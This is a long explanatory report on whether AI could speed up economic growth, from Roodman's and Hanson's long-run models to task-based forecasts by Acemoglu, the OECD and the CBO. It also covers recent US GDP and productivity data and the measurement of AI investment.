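Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, turned the long acceleration into a forecast that allows for accidents such as plagues and collapsing empires. His main data series runs from 10,000 BC to 2019. It begins with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion at 1990 prices, and ends at $73.6 trillion. In simplified form, his model is

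growth rate = s × outputᴮ + δ + random shock

Here s sets the overall pace, and δ covers gains and losses that do not depend on the size of the economy, such as equipment wearing out. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output therefore raises the first term by about 46% (2⁰·⁵⁵ ≈ 1.46).

The random shocks give each run of the model a different history. In one of the twenty runs Roodman plotted, the economy explodes before 3000 BC, while in others it still has not exploded by AD 5000. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated paths.

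When the model starts from 2019, its median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years on either side. In the model, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. The median year in which growth first reaches 30 per cent is 2043.

Roodman also tested whether the model could have predicted each observation from earlier data alone, and described the results in a less technical account for Open Philanthropy. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, while all four observations since 1990 were unusually low. Growth was therefore faster during the industrial revolution than the model predicted from earlier data, and has recently been slower.

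This recent shortfall changes the forecast a lot. Without the shocks and δ, the earlier formula for the date of a singularity applies, with B in place of ε. By that formula, a singularity 28 years after 2019 would require the world economy to have been growing at about 6.5 per cent in 2019. At its actual rate of roughly 3 per cent, the singularity would come 61 years after 2019, or in about 2080.

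Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of growth suggest. He does not expect infinite output. When he adds natural resources that growth depletes, output collapses instead of exploding.

### Hanson's separate modes of growth

In Roodman's model the agricultural and industrial revolutions are ripples on one long curve. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, treats them as transitions between modes of steady growth, each with its own doubling time. A revision from May 2000 gives these estimates:

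| Mode | Time to double | Time to grow by half |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 131,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | 532 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 3.7 years |
| Next mode, if the pattern continues | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 5 to 9 days |

Farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. Hanson also found that hunting grew about 150 times as fast as the largest animal brains had over the previous 550 million years. Applying these three ratios to industry's doubling time gives the last row. He thought the transition could come within a century.

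The forecast of a two-week doubling time deserves little weight. It rests on three ratios, one of which isn't about an economy. Hanson also tried a simple sum of four exponential terms, which fits almost as well, but its next doubling time could be anything from 18 days to four years. When he fitted both models to data ending in 1900, the simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred model predicted only 22-fold.

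The world economy has also not come close to the 6.3-year doubling time that Hanson's model gives for the industrial mode, which is equivalent to growth of nearly 12 per cent a year. The model has industry becoming dominant in about 2020, but output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

The underlying data are also weak. The final version, Hanson (2000), notes that the oldest population figures Kremer used had never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and came with no citations to other sources. Hanson replaced them with newer estimates based partly on genetic evidence.

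Whether growth comes in separate modes is a more open question. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* divides the past into three phases and accepts that either continuous acceleration or a new mode could explain the most recent one. The difference matters for forecasting because forecasters could roughly extend the trend of a continuous acceleration, whereas separate modes would show only that another jump is possible.

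### Machines in place of people

Neither Roodman's model nor Hanson's contains AI. Davidson argues that AI could restart the feedback that ended around 1880, because firms can build more machines as output grows, much as families once raised more children.

He calls an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Machines and buildings are accumulable, but adding more of them alone brings diminishing returns. A billion extra laptops would make many workers more productive, but few people would be left to use the tenth billion. If AI systems could use the laptops as well as people do, the supply of workers would no longer be a limit. More ideas would raise output, some of that output would go toward more AI systems, and those systems would produce more ideas.

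An example from Roodman's plainer account for Open Philanthropy shows why growth would accelerate. Suppose an economy has one unit each of workers, equipment, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. With four times the output, the next generation can invest four times as much, which raises each input from two units to six and output ninefold, to 36.

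In this account, AI differs from electricity or computers because it adds to the number of minds doing research. In a later post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Davidson guesses that the world puts about 1,000 times as much effort into research as it did 2,000 years ago, because the population is about 30 times larger and the share of people doing research has risen by a similar factor. He thinks sufficiently advanced AI could multiply that effort by more than 100, but he expected the AI of the time, such as GPT-4, to raise productivity without permanently speeding up growth.

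The conditions are demanding. According to his summary for Open Philanthropy, AI must be able to replace people in most jobs, including advanced scientific research, starting businesses and running factories. If some essential work still needs people, it may limit growth in everything else.

Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century at 10 per cent or more. This is roughly the product of two estimates: a chance of over 30 per cent that human-level AI arrives early enough, and a chance of over a third that explosive growth then follows. The first estimate dates from 2021, so anyone who now expects such AI sooner should raise the overall estimate. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, make a similar argument and put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even.

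Davidson gave a higher probability, at least 25 per cent, to a world economy that by 2100 doubles only every 50 years or so. At that rate, about 1.4 per cent a year, the economy would take 29 years to grow by half. Stagnation follows from the same theory. If ideas keep getting harder to find, sustaining growth requires adding researchers faster than population growth is likely to allow. Growth would then slow unless machines made up for the shortage of researchers.

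### How much can the long record prove?

The historical argument is weakest if growth was flat for thousands of years and then jumped once, because there may then have been no feedback for AI to restore. Davidson acknowledges that most research on very long-run growth emphasises a structural change around the industrial revolution. Another jump would still be possible, but one jump is very little evidence of how often jumps happen.

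Counting every period since 10,000 BC as a separate observation also overstates the evidence. The world has had one industrial revolution, which spread between countries. Kremer's isolated regions come closest to independent trials, and there are only five.

The lack of acceleration in the leading economies since 1900 is harder to interpret. Davidson attributes it to families no longer having more children as output grew. A rival explanation is that research became much harder in the twentieth century, in which case AI researchers might soon face the same difficulty. Davidson tested this with several growth models and found that, even with the diminishing returns actually observed, growth would have kept accelerating if population had continued to respond to output. That is a reasonable answer, but it relies on models because nobody has seen a modern economy in which population still responds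 that way.

Roodman also notes that US population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, yet output per person kept growing at a similar rate. A growing share of people working in research, or ideas from abroad, could have made up the difference. Even so, the US record shows that population growth alone is a poor guide to a single country's economic growth.

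The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that the result depends on a "knife-edge" assumption. If machines do all the work and technology stays the same, growth eventually slows when doubling the machines slightly less than doubles output, but rises without limit when it slightly more than doubles output. The result is less fragile if technology also improves. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of how quickly research gets harder in the US and find that growth accelerates as long as doubling the machines raises output by more than about 60 per cent. Steady growth also depends on a precise assumption, since most models that explain technological progress produce a constant growth rate only if one parameter takes an exact value.

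History gives good reason not to treat growth of 2 or 3 per cent a year as a permanent ceiling. But it is almost no guide to when AI might raise that rate, because the feedback that sped up growth in the past depended on people rather than on machines that can replace them.

### Countries that have grown by 10 per cent a year or more

China is the usual example of how fast an economy can grow under favourable conditions, and even during its fastest catch-up it never sustained growth above 10 per cent a year. At that rate an economy grows by half in 4.3 years, faster than the US has managed outside wartime.

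Catch-up growth is a poor precedent for faster invention. A poor country can adopt machines and methods that richer countries have already developed, and its growth slows as it runs out of things to copy, as Japan's did. Kremer similarly notes that Belgium is rich because it can use technology from everywhere, although it has invented little of it.

China's growth is a better precedent for construction than for invention. China already had access to many of the designs it needed, but it still had to build the factories, power stations and homes and train people to run them. Its record suggests that about 10 per cent a year is close to the fastest that a large economy with a human workforce can put known technology to use. AI that only sped up invention would run into the same limit, so much faster growth would require machines to do the building too.

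Oil discoveries have produced growth above 30 per cent. Guyana, a country of fewer than a million people, began pumping oil offshore at the end of 2019 and has exceeded that rate in several years since. A new industry can raise growth this much when it is large compared with the existing economy. If an economy produces 100 and a new oilfield adds 50 in each of the next two years, growth is 50 per cent and then 33 per cent, even if the rest of the economy does not grow. The boost to growth ends once production levels off, leaving output higher but no longer growing unusually fast (a level effect).

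Guyana shows that GDP can grow by 30 per cent without most of the population becoming 30 per cent more productive. But it relied on a much larger world economy to supply equipment, expertise and money, and to buy its oil. The world as a whole has no outside suppliers or customers, so to grow that fast it would have to produce more of almost everything the new industry needed.

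## Is AI already raising US growth?

AI is raising US output a little, mostly because companies are spending heavily on data centres and rising share prices have made some households richer. There is much less evidence that firms produce more when they use AI. Data-centre construction stops adding to growth once spending levels off, but a technology that keeps making workers more productive could raise growth for decades.

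### Growth and productivity since 2025

Real GDP grew by 2.1 per cent in 2025, according to MFD.RU's *ВВП США в III квартале вырос на 4.3%* (2026). Quarterly growth was uneven, and the first estimates were often far off. The table gives annualised rates from successive Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) releases, including *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Updated Estimate), GDP by Industry* (2026) and *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026).

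| Quarter | First estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| Q4 2025 | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Q1 2026 | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Q2 2026 | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Q3 2026 | 3.4% | 4.3% |

The later estimate differs from the first by 0.6 points on average. The figure in the last row may change again on 23 December, when the Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes its third estimate, but a separate measure supports it. The bureau also adds up what people and companies earn, which in principle should equal what they produce, and this total grew at a rate of 4.4 per cent after inflation.

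Productivity growth is just as erratic. RTTNews' *U.S. Labor Productivity Surges Much More Than Expected In Q3* (2026) gave annualised rates of 4.1 and 4.9 per cent for the second and third quarters of 2025. The same quarters of 2026 came in at 2.1 and 3.6 per cent. (The last figure may well rise, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics published it three weeks before the November revision to GDP.)

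Annual figures are more informative. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) reports the latest official figures, which show productivity growth of 3.2 per cent in 2024 and 2.3 per cent in 2025. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026 it was 2.1 per cent, so productivity growth has slowed while spending on AI has risen sharply.

A longer comparison gives more support to the idea that AI is raising growth. Output per hour has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019, according to the official figures in The Tribune. At the newer rate, output per hour grows by half in less than 19 years instead of 27.

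But the faster period began three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It also includes the pandemic, when restaurants and hotels laid off many workers whose output per hour was below average, which temporarily raised the average. AI may explain some of the extra 0.7 points a year, but not all of it.

### Why spending on imported chips adds little to GDP

The third quarter of 2026 looks at first like an AI boom. Business investment grew at a rate of 12.7 per cent, the fastest since 2020, as Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reported from the first estimate. Investment in computers grew at 37.4 per cent and in software at 9.6 per cent. In the second estimate, the kinds of spending that make up GDP contributed as follows:

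| Third quarter of 2026 | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Investment | 3.7 |
| Consumer spending | 2.8 |
| Government spending and exports together | 0.4 |
| Imports | −2.6 |
| GDP growth | 4.3 |

The 3.7 points include houses, factories and changes in inventories (goods that firms have in stock) as well as AI investment, so they don't establish that AI investment produced most of the growth. BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) attributed the rise in investment mainly to inventories and equipment. James Hamilton's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (Econbrowser, 2026) found that inventories made the biggest difference between the second quarter and the third.

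The other problem is imports. Suppose a company building a data centre spends $70 million on imported servers and $30 million on American builders, electricians and materials. Investment rises by $100 million and imports by $70 million, so GDP rises by $30 million. If the servers are still in a warehouse at the end of the quarter, they count as inventories instead of equipment, but GDP still rises by $30 million.

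Menzie Chinn did this calculation for the whole country in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). He compared investment in computers and software with imports of computers, computer parts and semiconductors. In the third quarter, the two contributions roughly cancelled out. Chinn's investment figure leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which uses mostly local labour, so the true net contribution was probably above zero.

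Some commentators have made the opposite mistake of looking only at imports, although most imported AI equipment also appears in the accounts as investment or inventories. If companies had not bought that equipment, both entries would disappear, and GDP would be no higher. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) concluded that AI was holding the economy back, citing analysts who calculated that imports of AI-related equipment took about 1.5 points off growth.

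In September 2025, the economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software had accounted for 92 per cent of US GDP growth in the first half of the year. Many people took this to mean that the economy would hardly have grown without AI.

The arithmetic was correct, but the conclusion does not follow. The category includes ordinary office computers and payroll software, and the calculation did not subtract imports. If consumer spending adds 1 point to growth in a quarter, AI investment adds 0.9 and imported AI equipment subtracts 0.9, total growth is 1 per cent. AI investment equals 90 per cent of that growth, but the economy would have grown just as fast without AI.

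The share was also high because total growth was low. When growth picked up in the third quarter of 2025, information-processing equipment contributed only 0.16 of the 4.3 percentage points in the initial estimate, according to ABA Banking Journal's *GDP increased 4.3% in Q3* (2025). That figure leaves out software, but it shows how much such shares vary from one quarter to the next.

### How large would the economy be without the building boom?

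National accounts record what companies bought, so they cannot show what builders, lenders and shoppers would have done without the AI boom. Furman (2026) tried to estimate this in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*. He removed the data-centre boom from FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's large model of the economy, and compared the result with what actually happened.

In the simulation, building data centres has raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent. Adding the associated rise in share prices brings the total to 0.6 per cent, because shareholders spend some of their gains. The two together have lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points. Furman cautions that these estimates come from a single model.

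These are increases in the level of GDP. In an economy growing at 2 per cent a year, a 0.6 per cent increase equals less than four months of growth.

Other estimates are a little higher. The consultancy Capital Economics, cited in CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular* (2026), thinks AI investment added about 0.3 percentage points to growth in 2025 and will add about the same in 2026. Morningstar's *US Economic Outlook* (2026) puts the contribution in 2025 at 0.4 points. Two years at 0.3 points would raise GDP by 0.6 per cent, twice Furman's figure for construction alone. His figure is likely lower partly because his model includes changes in interest rates. The economy was already close to full employment, so extra demand pushed rates up, and higher rates reduced spending on housing and other things people buy with borrowed money.

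Part of what AI adds to GDP replaces other output, because an electrician who is wiring a data centre can't wire a house at the same time. There are signs of this in the data. Housing investment fell at a rate of 3.3 per cent in the third quarter. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* adds that investment in structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, and that businesses in several parts of the country cannot find construction workers.

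The effect of share prices is harder to measure, but it is consistent with the income figures. Consumer spending grew at 3.8 per cent in the first estimate for the third quarter, while total wages had risen by only about 0.6 per cent over the year after inflation. The National Memo points out that households could not have paid for that much extra spending out of wages. Some drew on savings, and richer households were probably spending their stock-market gains.

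This demand can also disappear. Capital Economics estimates that a 10 per cent fall in AI spending would take about 0.1 percentage points off growth that year. A fall in share prices could do more damage. Furman notes that in the Federal Reserve's model, losing both the data-centre boom and the stock gains would have roughly the opposite effect of gaining them.

### Is GDP missing what AI produces?

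Any mistake in a price index also affects real GDP. For example, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026), November's upward revision to investment came mostly from software, and mostly because software prices were revised. If companies spent the same amount and prices were lower than first estimated, they must have bought more software.

Lower prices explain only part of the 0.9-point revision to real growth. A change in prices alone would leave nominal GDP unchanged, but the agency also raised its estimate of nominal growth from 5.6 to 6.2 per cent. That accounts for about 0.6 points of the revision, leaving roughly 0.3 points for lower prices. Even those 0.3 points are as large as some estimates of what AI investment adds to growth in a year.

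Computer prices fell for decades, but strong demand for chips pushed them up at an annual rate of 13.1 per cent in the third quarter, according to The National Memo. Real spending on computers grew at a rate of 37.4 per cent, so spending in dollars grew at about 55 per cent (1.374 × 1.131 = 1.554). Announced increases in AI budgets therefore overstate how much computing power companies are adding.

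The services that AI companies sell are harder to measure. A subscription may cost the same as it did two years ago but do far more, and growth statistics will miss that improvement if the price index ignores it. The paper *Measuring the AI Economy* estimates that quality-adjusted AI output is growing by more than 2,000 per cent a year, or at least 21-fold.

Such a figure could matter even for a small industry. Suppose AI services make up 0.2 per cent of final spending. In one year their quality-adjusted quantity rises 21-fold, customers spend three times as much on them, and nothing else in the economy changes. The price per unit of AI therefore falls to a seventh of its old level. The extra AI raises real GDP by 4.0 per cent if valued at the old price and by about 0.6 per cent if valued at the new one. The official formula gives 2.3 per cent, the geometric average of the two results.

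A correction that large would roughly double measured growth. The actual correction would probably be much smaller, because businesses buy many AI services to use in their own production. If a law firm pays $10,000 for an AI service and charges its clients the same as before, the AI company's contribution to GDP rises by $10,000 and the law firm's falls by $10,000. Better price data would change how statisticians divide growth between the two companies, but total GDP would rise only if the law firm produced more.

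A 21-fold increase in AI output also probably doesn't make customers anything like 21 times better off. People use a scarce service for their most valuable tasks first, then for less important ones as it gets cheaper. In the example, customers were willing to pay only three times as much for 21 times the quantity.

GDP also leaves out benefits that nobody pays for. If a family gets tax advice from a free chatbot instead of paying an adviser $200, GDP falls by $200 unless the family spends the money on something else, but the family is better off either way. Living standards could therefore grow somewhat faster than GDP, but a free service that saves people money does not make GDP grow by half any sooner.

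### Why productivity gains may take years

When the Census Bureau began asking US firms about AI in 2023, fewer than one in twenty said they used it to produce goods or services. Use has spread, but most firms still do not use AI. Many of the firms that use it have given it to individual employees without changing how the business works.

Electricity followed a similar path. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882. In 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not supply half until about 1920, as the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990).

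Electric motors worked well enough in 1900, but factories were designed for steam. One steam engine drove every machine in the building through shafts and belts, so owners put the machines that needed the most power close to the engine and often stacked workshops on several floors. The first owners to electrify replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts. They saved some fuel, but production hardly changed.

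The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order the work passed between them, usually in a single-storey building with better light and more room to move materials. But this meant designing a new factory, and few owners wanted to scrap an old one that still made money. Manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

An insurance company that lets its staff draft letters with AI is a bit like a factory with one large motor. The insurer might gain much more by letting software settle routine claims, but it would first have to rewrite its procedures, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. AI may still spread faster than electricity did, because it runs on computers and networks that companies already have.

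Reorganising a business can lower measured productivity for a while. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve in a 2021 paper of that name. Statisticians record a machine that a company buys as an investment, but when employees spend months redesigning how they work, the statistics include their hours and usually not the value of the new design.

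Suppose 100 employees produce 100 units a year. The company moves ten of them to a redesign project, and output falls to 90, so measured output per worker falls by 10 per cent. If the new design is worth as much as the ten missing units, true productivity has not changed. The next year all 100 employees return to production and make 110 units. Measured productivity rises by 22 per cent, although output is only 10 per cent higher than at the start. The statistics understate productivity growth during the reorganisation and overstate it afterwards.

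Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated the effect of unrecorded investment for earlier computer technology. When they included the investment that had accompanied hardware and software, the level of US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than in the official statistics.

Disappointing productivity figures fit this theory, but they also fit the simpler explanation that AI isn't very useful yet. If the J-curve explains them, firms should be spending heavily on reorganisation now, and those that reorganised first should already be pulling ahead of similar firms. Little is visible so far in the economy as a whole. Furman believes AI has begun to raise productivity but describes the signs as small and debatable.

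### Stanford's tracker of an economic singularity

Quarterly growth would be a poor early warning of explosive growth, because it is erratic and other measures might move first. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* therefore follows 12 indicators. It builds on a 2021 paper by the economist William Nordhaus, who proposed six tests of whether growth was about to accelerate and concluded that it was not.

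The researchers kept three of Nordhaus's tests, including a rising share of income going to the owners of capital. They dropped one because its meaning was unclear. Nordhaus expected capital to grow faster than output, but if machines could do all the work, each machine might eventually produce more, and the ratio of capital to output would fall. These were the readings in June 2026:

| Indicator | Evidence of takeoff |
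|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral |
| TFP growth | Neutral |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income | Strong |
| Capital's share along the supply chain, electronics | Neutral |
| Capital's share along the supply chain, highest of any industry | Neutral |
| Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild |
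| Software as a share of software and research capital | Mild |
| Software and research as a share of business capital | Strong |
| Growth in energy consumption | Neutral |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild |

Interest rates are on the list because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer higher rates. The supply-chain indicators measure the share of spending on a product that goes to capital, counting the product's parts, the materials in those parts and so on. At 100 per cent, machines would make the product and everything in it without paid human labour.

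To judge each indicator, the researchers estimate its trend and normal fluctuations from data that usually start in 1997 and end in 2019. They then simulate thousands of possible paths after 2019 and compare the average of the past year's data with the simulated range. A reading at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of a takeoff, and one between the 80th and 95th counts as mild evidence. Readings at or below the 20th percentile count against a takeoff, and the rest are neutral.

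The simulations assume that each indicator stays around the level its trend had reached in 2010, rather than continuing the trend. The researchers chose this because they regard a long upward trend as evidence in itself. But it means that an indicator can produce a strong reading just by rising as it did before modern AI existed. Both strong readings are of this kind. Capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business capital have long been rising, and the researchers describe each as continuing its historical trend.

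If nothing unusual were happening and the 12 indicators were independent, about 2.4 of them would reach at least the 80th percentile by chance. Five did, but the indicators are not independent, since three of them measure the growing importance of computers, software and research in the capital stock. The researchers conclude that there is no decisive evidence of a takeoff.

Later data have not changed these findings much. Labour's share of output fell to 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, which is consistent with the strong reading for capital. The supply-chain indicators are more closely tied to the mechanism that could make growth explosive, because they would rise if machines were building more machines with less and less human work. But in electronics, which makes the chips, capital's share has been flat or slightly falling.

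## Why do many economists project gains of one percentage point a year or less?

Most of these projections use a version of what Haskel and Corrado call "task accounting", which they describe as the prevailing method. Economists estimate how much of today's work AI will take over or speed up in the next ten years, and multiply that by the cost saving. Estimates of AI's contribution to yearly labour productivity growth in the research they review range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points, so the results depend heavily on the choice of inputs.

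### Hulten's theorem

The calculation relies on a result that the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978. For AI, economists write it as:

TFP gain = share of GDP affected × average cost saving there

Suppose an economy spends $100 on production, and $5 of that pays for drafting documents. New software cuts the cost of drafting by 20 per cent, which saves $1. The economy can now produce the same things for $99 and use the spare people and equipment to produce about 1 per cent more. The amount that firms spend on drafting already reflects its value to them, so economists can estimate this gain without tracing how drafting affects every other industry.

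This works only if markets are competitive enough for prices to reflect costs and the change is small. If drafting became almost free, firms might draft far more documents or find new uses for them, and the original $5 would no longer be a good measure of drafting's importance.

### Acemoglu's four inputs

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to AI in a paper he first circulated in 2024. The calculation has four steps:

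| Step | Input | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI will pay | 23% | 4.6% |
| Saving on labour costs in those tasks | 27% | 1.24% |
| Labour's share of the cost of those tasks | 57% | 0.71% |

A task is "exposed" if AI could greatly reduce the time it takes. The 23 per cent comes from a study of computer vision, which compared the cost of AI systems with the wages they would save. The 27 per cent is the average of two experiments, in which professionals gained 40 per cent from ChatGPT and customer-service staff gained 14 per cent. The last step is needed because AI makes only the labour cheaper, and firms still have to pay for buildings and equipment.

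The result is a TFP gain of about 0.7 per cent over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu considers even this too high, because the experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. An AI can learn fairly easily whether it has solved a customer's problem, but a business strategy is much harder to judge because its success depends on the circumstances and may take years to show. Allowing for these harder tasks lowers the ten-year estimate to less than 0.53 per cent.

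That would be a very small effect for a major technology. During the computer revival of 1995–2004, TFP grew 1.1 points a year faster than in the previous two decades, about sixteen times the gain Acemoglu expects from AI.

### How the same formula can give ten times as much

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept Acemoglu's formula but chose different inputs. Changing them one at a time shows where the difference comes from:

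| Inputs | Gain over ten years | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 0.7% | 0.07 |
| Exposed tasks: 60% instead of 20% | 2.1% | 0.21 |
| Also, AI pays in 50% of them instead of 23% | 4.6% | 0.46 |
| Also, labour cost saving of 40% instead of 27% | 6.8% | 0.68 |

The largest change has the weakest support. Two studies that assessed jobs task by task found that 18.5 and 19.9 per cent of the work was exposed. The 60 per cent figure comes from a study of the abilities each job requires. It is also a share of tasks, which Aghion and Bunel assume is similar to the share of GDP.

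The change from 23 to 50 per cent is easier to defend. Acemoglu's figure is the share of vision tasks in which AI was worth using at the prices of the time, so applying it to the next ten years assumes that AI never gets cheaper. Computing costs had been falling by about 22 per cent a year. At that rate, the vision study's projections imply that AI would be worth using in about half of the tasks within ten years. If costs fell by 50 per cent a year, the share would be about 80 per cent.

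The larger cost saving comes partly from an experiment in which programmers gained 56 per cent. Acemoglu excluded it because the programmers had only one narrow task. Aghion and Bunel also used a later result from the customer-service study, where the gain rose to about 25 per cent after staff had used the tool for a few months. With the lowest and highest plausible values for every input, their estimate ranges from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year.

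They also made an estimate from history. Labour productivity in Europe grew 1.3 points a year faster during the electrification of the 1920s than before the First World War. In the United States it grew 0.8 points a year faster in 1996–2007 than in the preceding decade. If AI is comparable, it should add 0.8 to 1.3 points a year. These precedents are not evidence that AI is comparable, and in both cases growth later fell below its earlier rate.

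Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, developed a more detailed version of the method. Their 2024 study estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 points a year to US TFP growth, according to Cunningham's 2025 compilation, *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*. They assumed a cost saving of 30 per cent, close to Acemoglu's 27. Changing only that input would raise Acemoglu's ten-year gain from 0.71 to 0.79 per cent. His formula would give the OECD's result only if AI were used for roughly 15 to 35 per cent of all work, instead of 4.6 per cent.

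The OECD model also includes links between industries. If AI makes accounting cheaper, every industry that buys accounting services benefits. But prices may fall so much in industries that AI improves a lot that those industries make up a smaller share of the economy, and industries that improve slowly make up a larger share. Economists call this the Baumol effect.

More recent OECD estimates are higher. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) covers 65 US industries and finds that AI could add up to 0.9 points a year to TFP growth, with the largest gains in knowledge-intensive services. A 2026 OECD report on the G7 countries, summarised by Conversable Economist, puts the gain in labour productivity at up to 1.3 points a year if AI becomes more capable and spreads as quickly as mobile phones did. With slow adoption, the estimate is 0.2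 to 0.4 points.

### Forecasts for TFP, labour productivity and GDP

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated in 2025 that AI would raise GDP by 1.5 per cent by 2035. Cunningham lists its main assumptions: about 10 per cent of GDP is work where using AI will eventually be profitable, 40 to 50 per cent of workers use it by the end of the first decade, and labour cost savings rise from 25 per cent towards 40 per cent. Multiplying rough values for the three gives 10% × 50% × 30% = 1.5%. The projected gain approaches 3 per cent by 2055 and reaches 3.7 per cent by 2075, so most of the effect on growth is over within a few decades.

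Goldman Sachs was much more optimistic in 2023. It projected that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for ten years, assuming AI could take over as much as a quarter of current work. But those ten years begin only after most businesses have adopted AI, not in 2023.

Haskel has also tried a different method, based on past investment in software, data and other intangible assets. According to the abstract of a talk at MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, his central estimate is that AI will add as much as 1 point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe.

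The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic forecasts for Congress, expects AI to raise output by only 1 per cent by 2036, according to Fortune (2026). Quartz quotes the CBO as basing its estimate on generative AI applications "currently in production", which suggests that the forecast gives little weight to better systems that may follow.

| Projection | Measure | Extra growth, points a year |
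|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP | 0.07 |
| OECD, 2024 | TFP | 0.25–0.6 |
| Aghion and Bunel, task formula | TFP | 0.68 |
| Filippucci and colleagues | TFP | up to 0.9 |
| OECD, 2024 | Labour productivity | 0.4–0.9 |
| Aghion and Bunel, historical comparison | Labour productivity | 0.8–1.3 |
| Haskel | Labour productivity | up to 1 |
| OECD, 2026, fast adoption | Labour productivity | up to 1.3 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | Labour productivity | 1.5 |
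| CBO, 2026 | GDP | 0.1 |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | GDP | 0.15 |

The OECD's 2024 study appears twice because the same gain is larger when measured as labour productivity, which also reflects the extra investment that higher TFP brings. For the same reason, Acemoglu's 0.07 points of TFP become 0.12 points of labour productivity in Haskel and Corrado's review.

CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects average GDP growth of 1.8 per cent a year from 2027 to 2036. In the summary of its full forecast (CBO, 2026), CBO lists AI among the reasons for faster productivity growth but expects an ageing population to hold back the supply of workers. The Trump administration expects GDP growth of 3.0 per cent a year, according to AEI, a think tank in Washington. The economy would take almost 23 years to grow by half at CBO's rate, and less than 14 at the administration's.

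Without AI, the CBO's growth forecast would be about 1.7 per cent a year, and the economy would take 24 years to grow by half. If AI adds 0.1 percentage points a year for ten years and growth then returns to 1.7 per cent, the economy reaches that size about six months sooner. Adding 0.7 points for ten years makes it four years sooner, and adding 1.5 points makes it almost nine.

### The Council of Economic Advisers' range

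*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the president's Council of Economic Advisers, reviews nine studies of AI's effect on GDP and gives a range from 1 per cent to more than 45 per cent. The same review appears in the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*.

The estimates in this range are not really comparable, because some are for the United States and others for the world, and they cover eight years, ten years or an unspecified long run. The council gives Acemoglu's estimate as a rise in GDP of 0.9 to 1.6 per cent over ten years. The last entry, from a 2001 paper by Robin Hanson, is growth of at least 45 per cent every year if machines can do everything people do. Ten years of growth at 45 per cent would make the economy about 41 times as large.

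The largest ten-year estimate is a rise in GDP of 20 to 45 per cent, from a working paper published by the Bank for International Settlements. According to Cunningham, the paper uses a productivity increase of 1.5 points a year from earlier studies, including the one by Goldman Sachs, rather than its own estimate, and models the effects on the economy. That increase alone would raise output by 16 per cent in ten years. The rest comes from additional investment and links between industries.

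The Council of Economic Advisers also thinks recent investment has "seemingly" ruled out the lowest estimates, because AI-related investment raised GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3 per cent in the first half of 2025. This is a weak argument, because Acemoglu was estimating productivity gains, and a construction boom isn't evidence against his estimate. His estimate would look too low if firms using AI were producing much more with the same workers and equipment.

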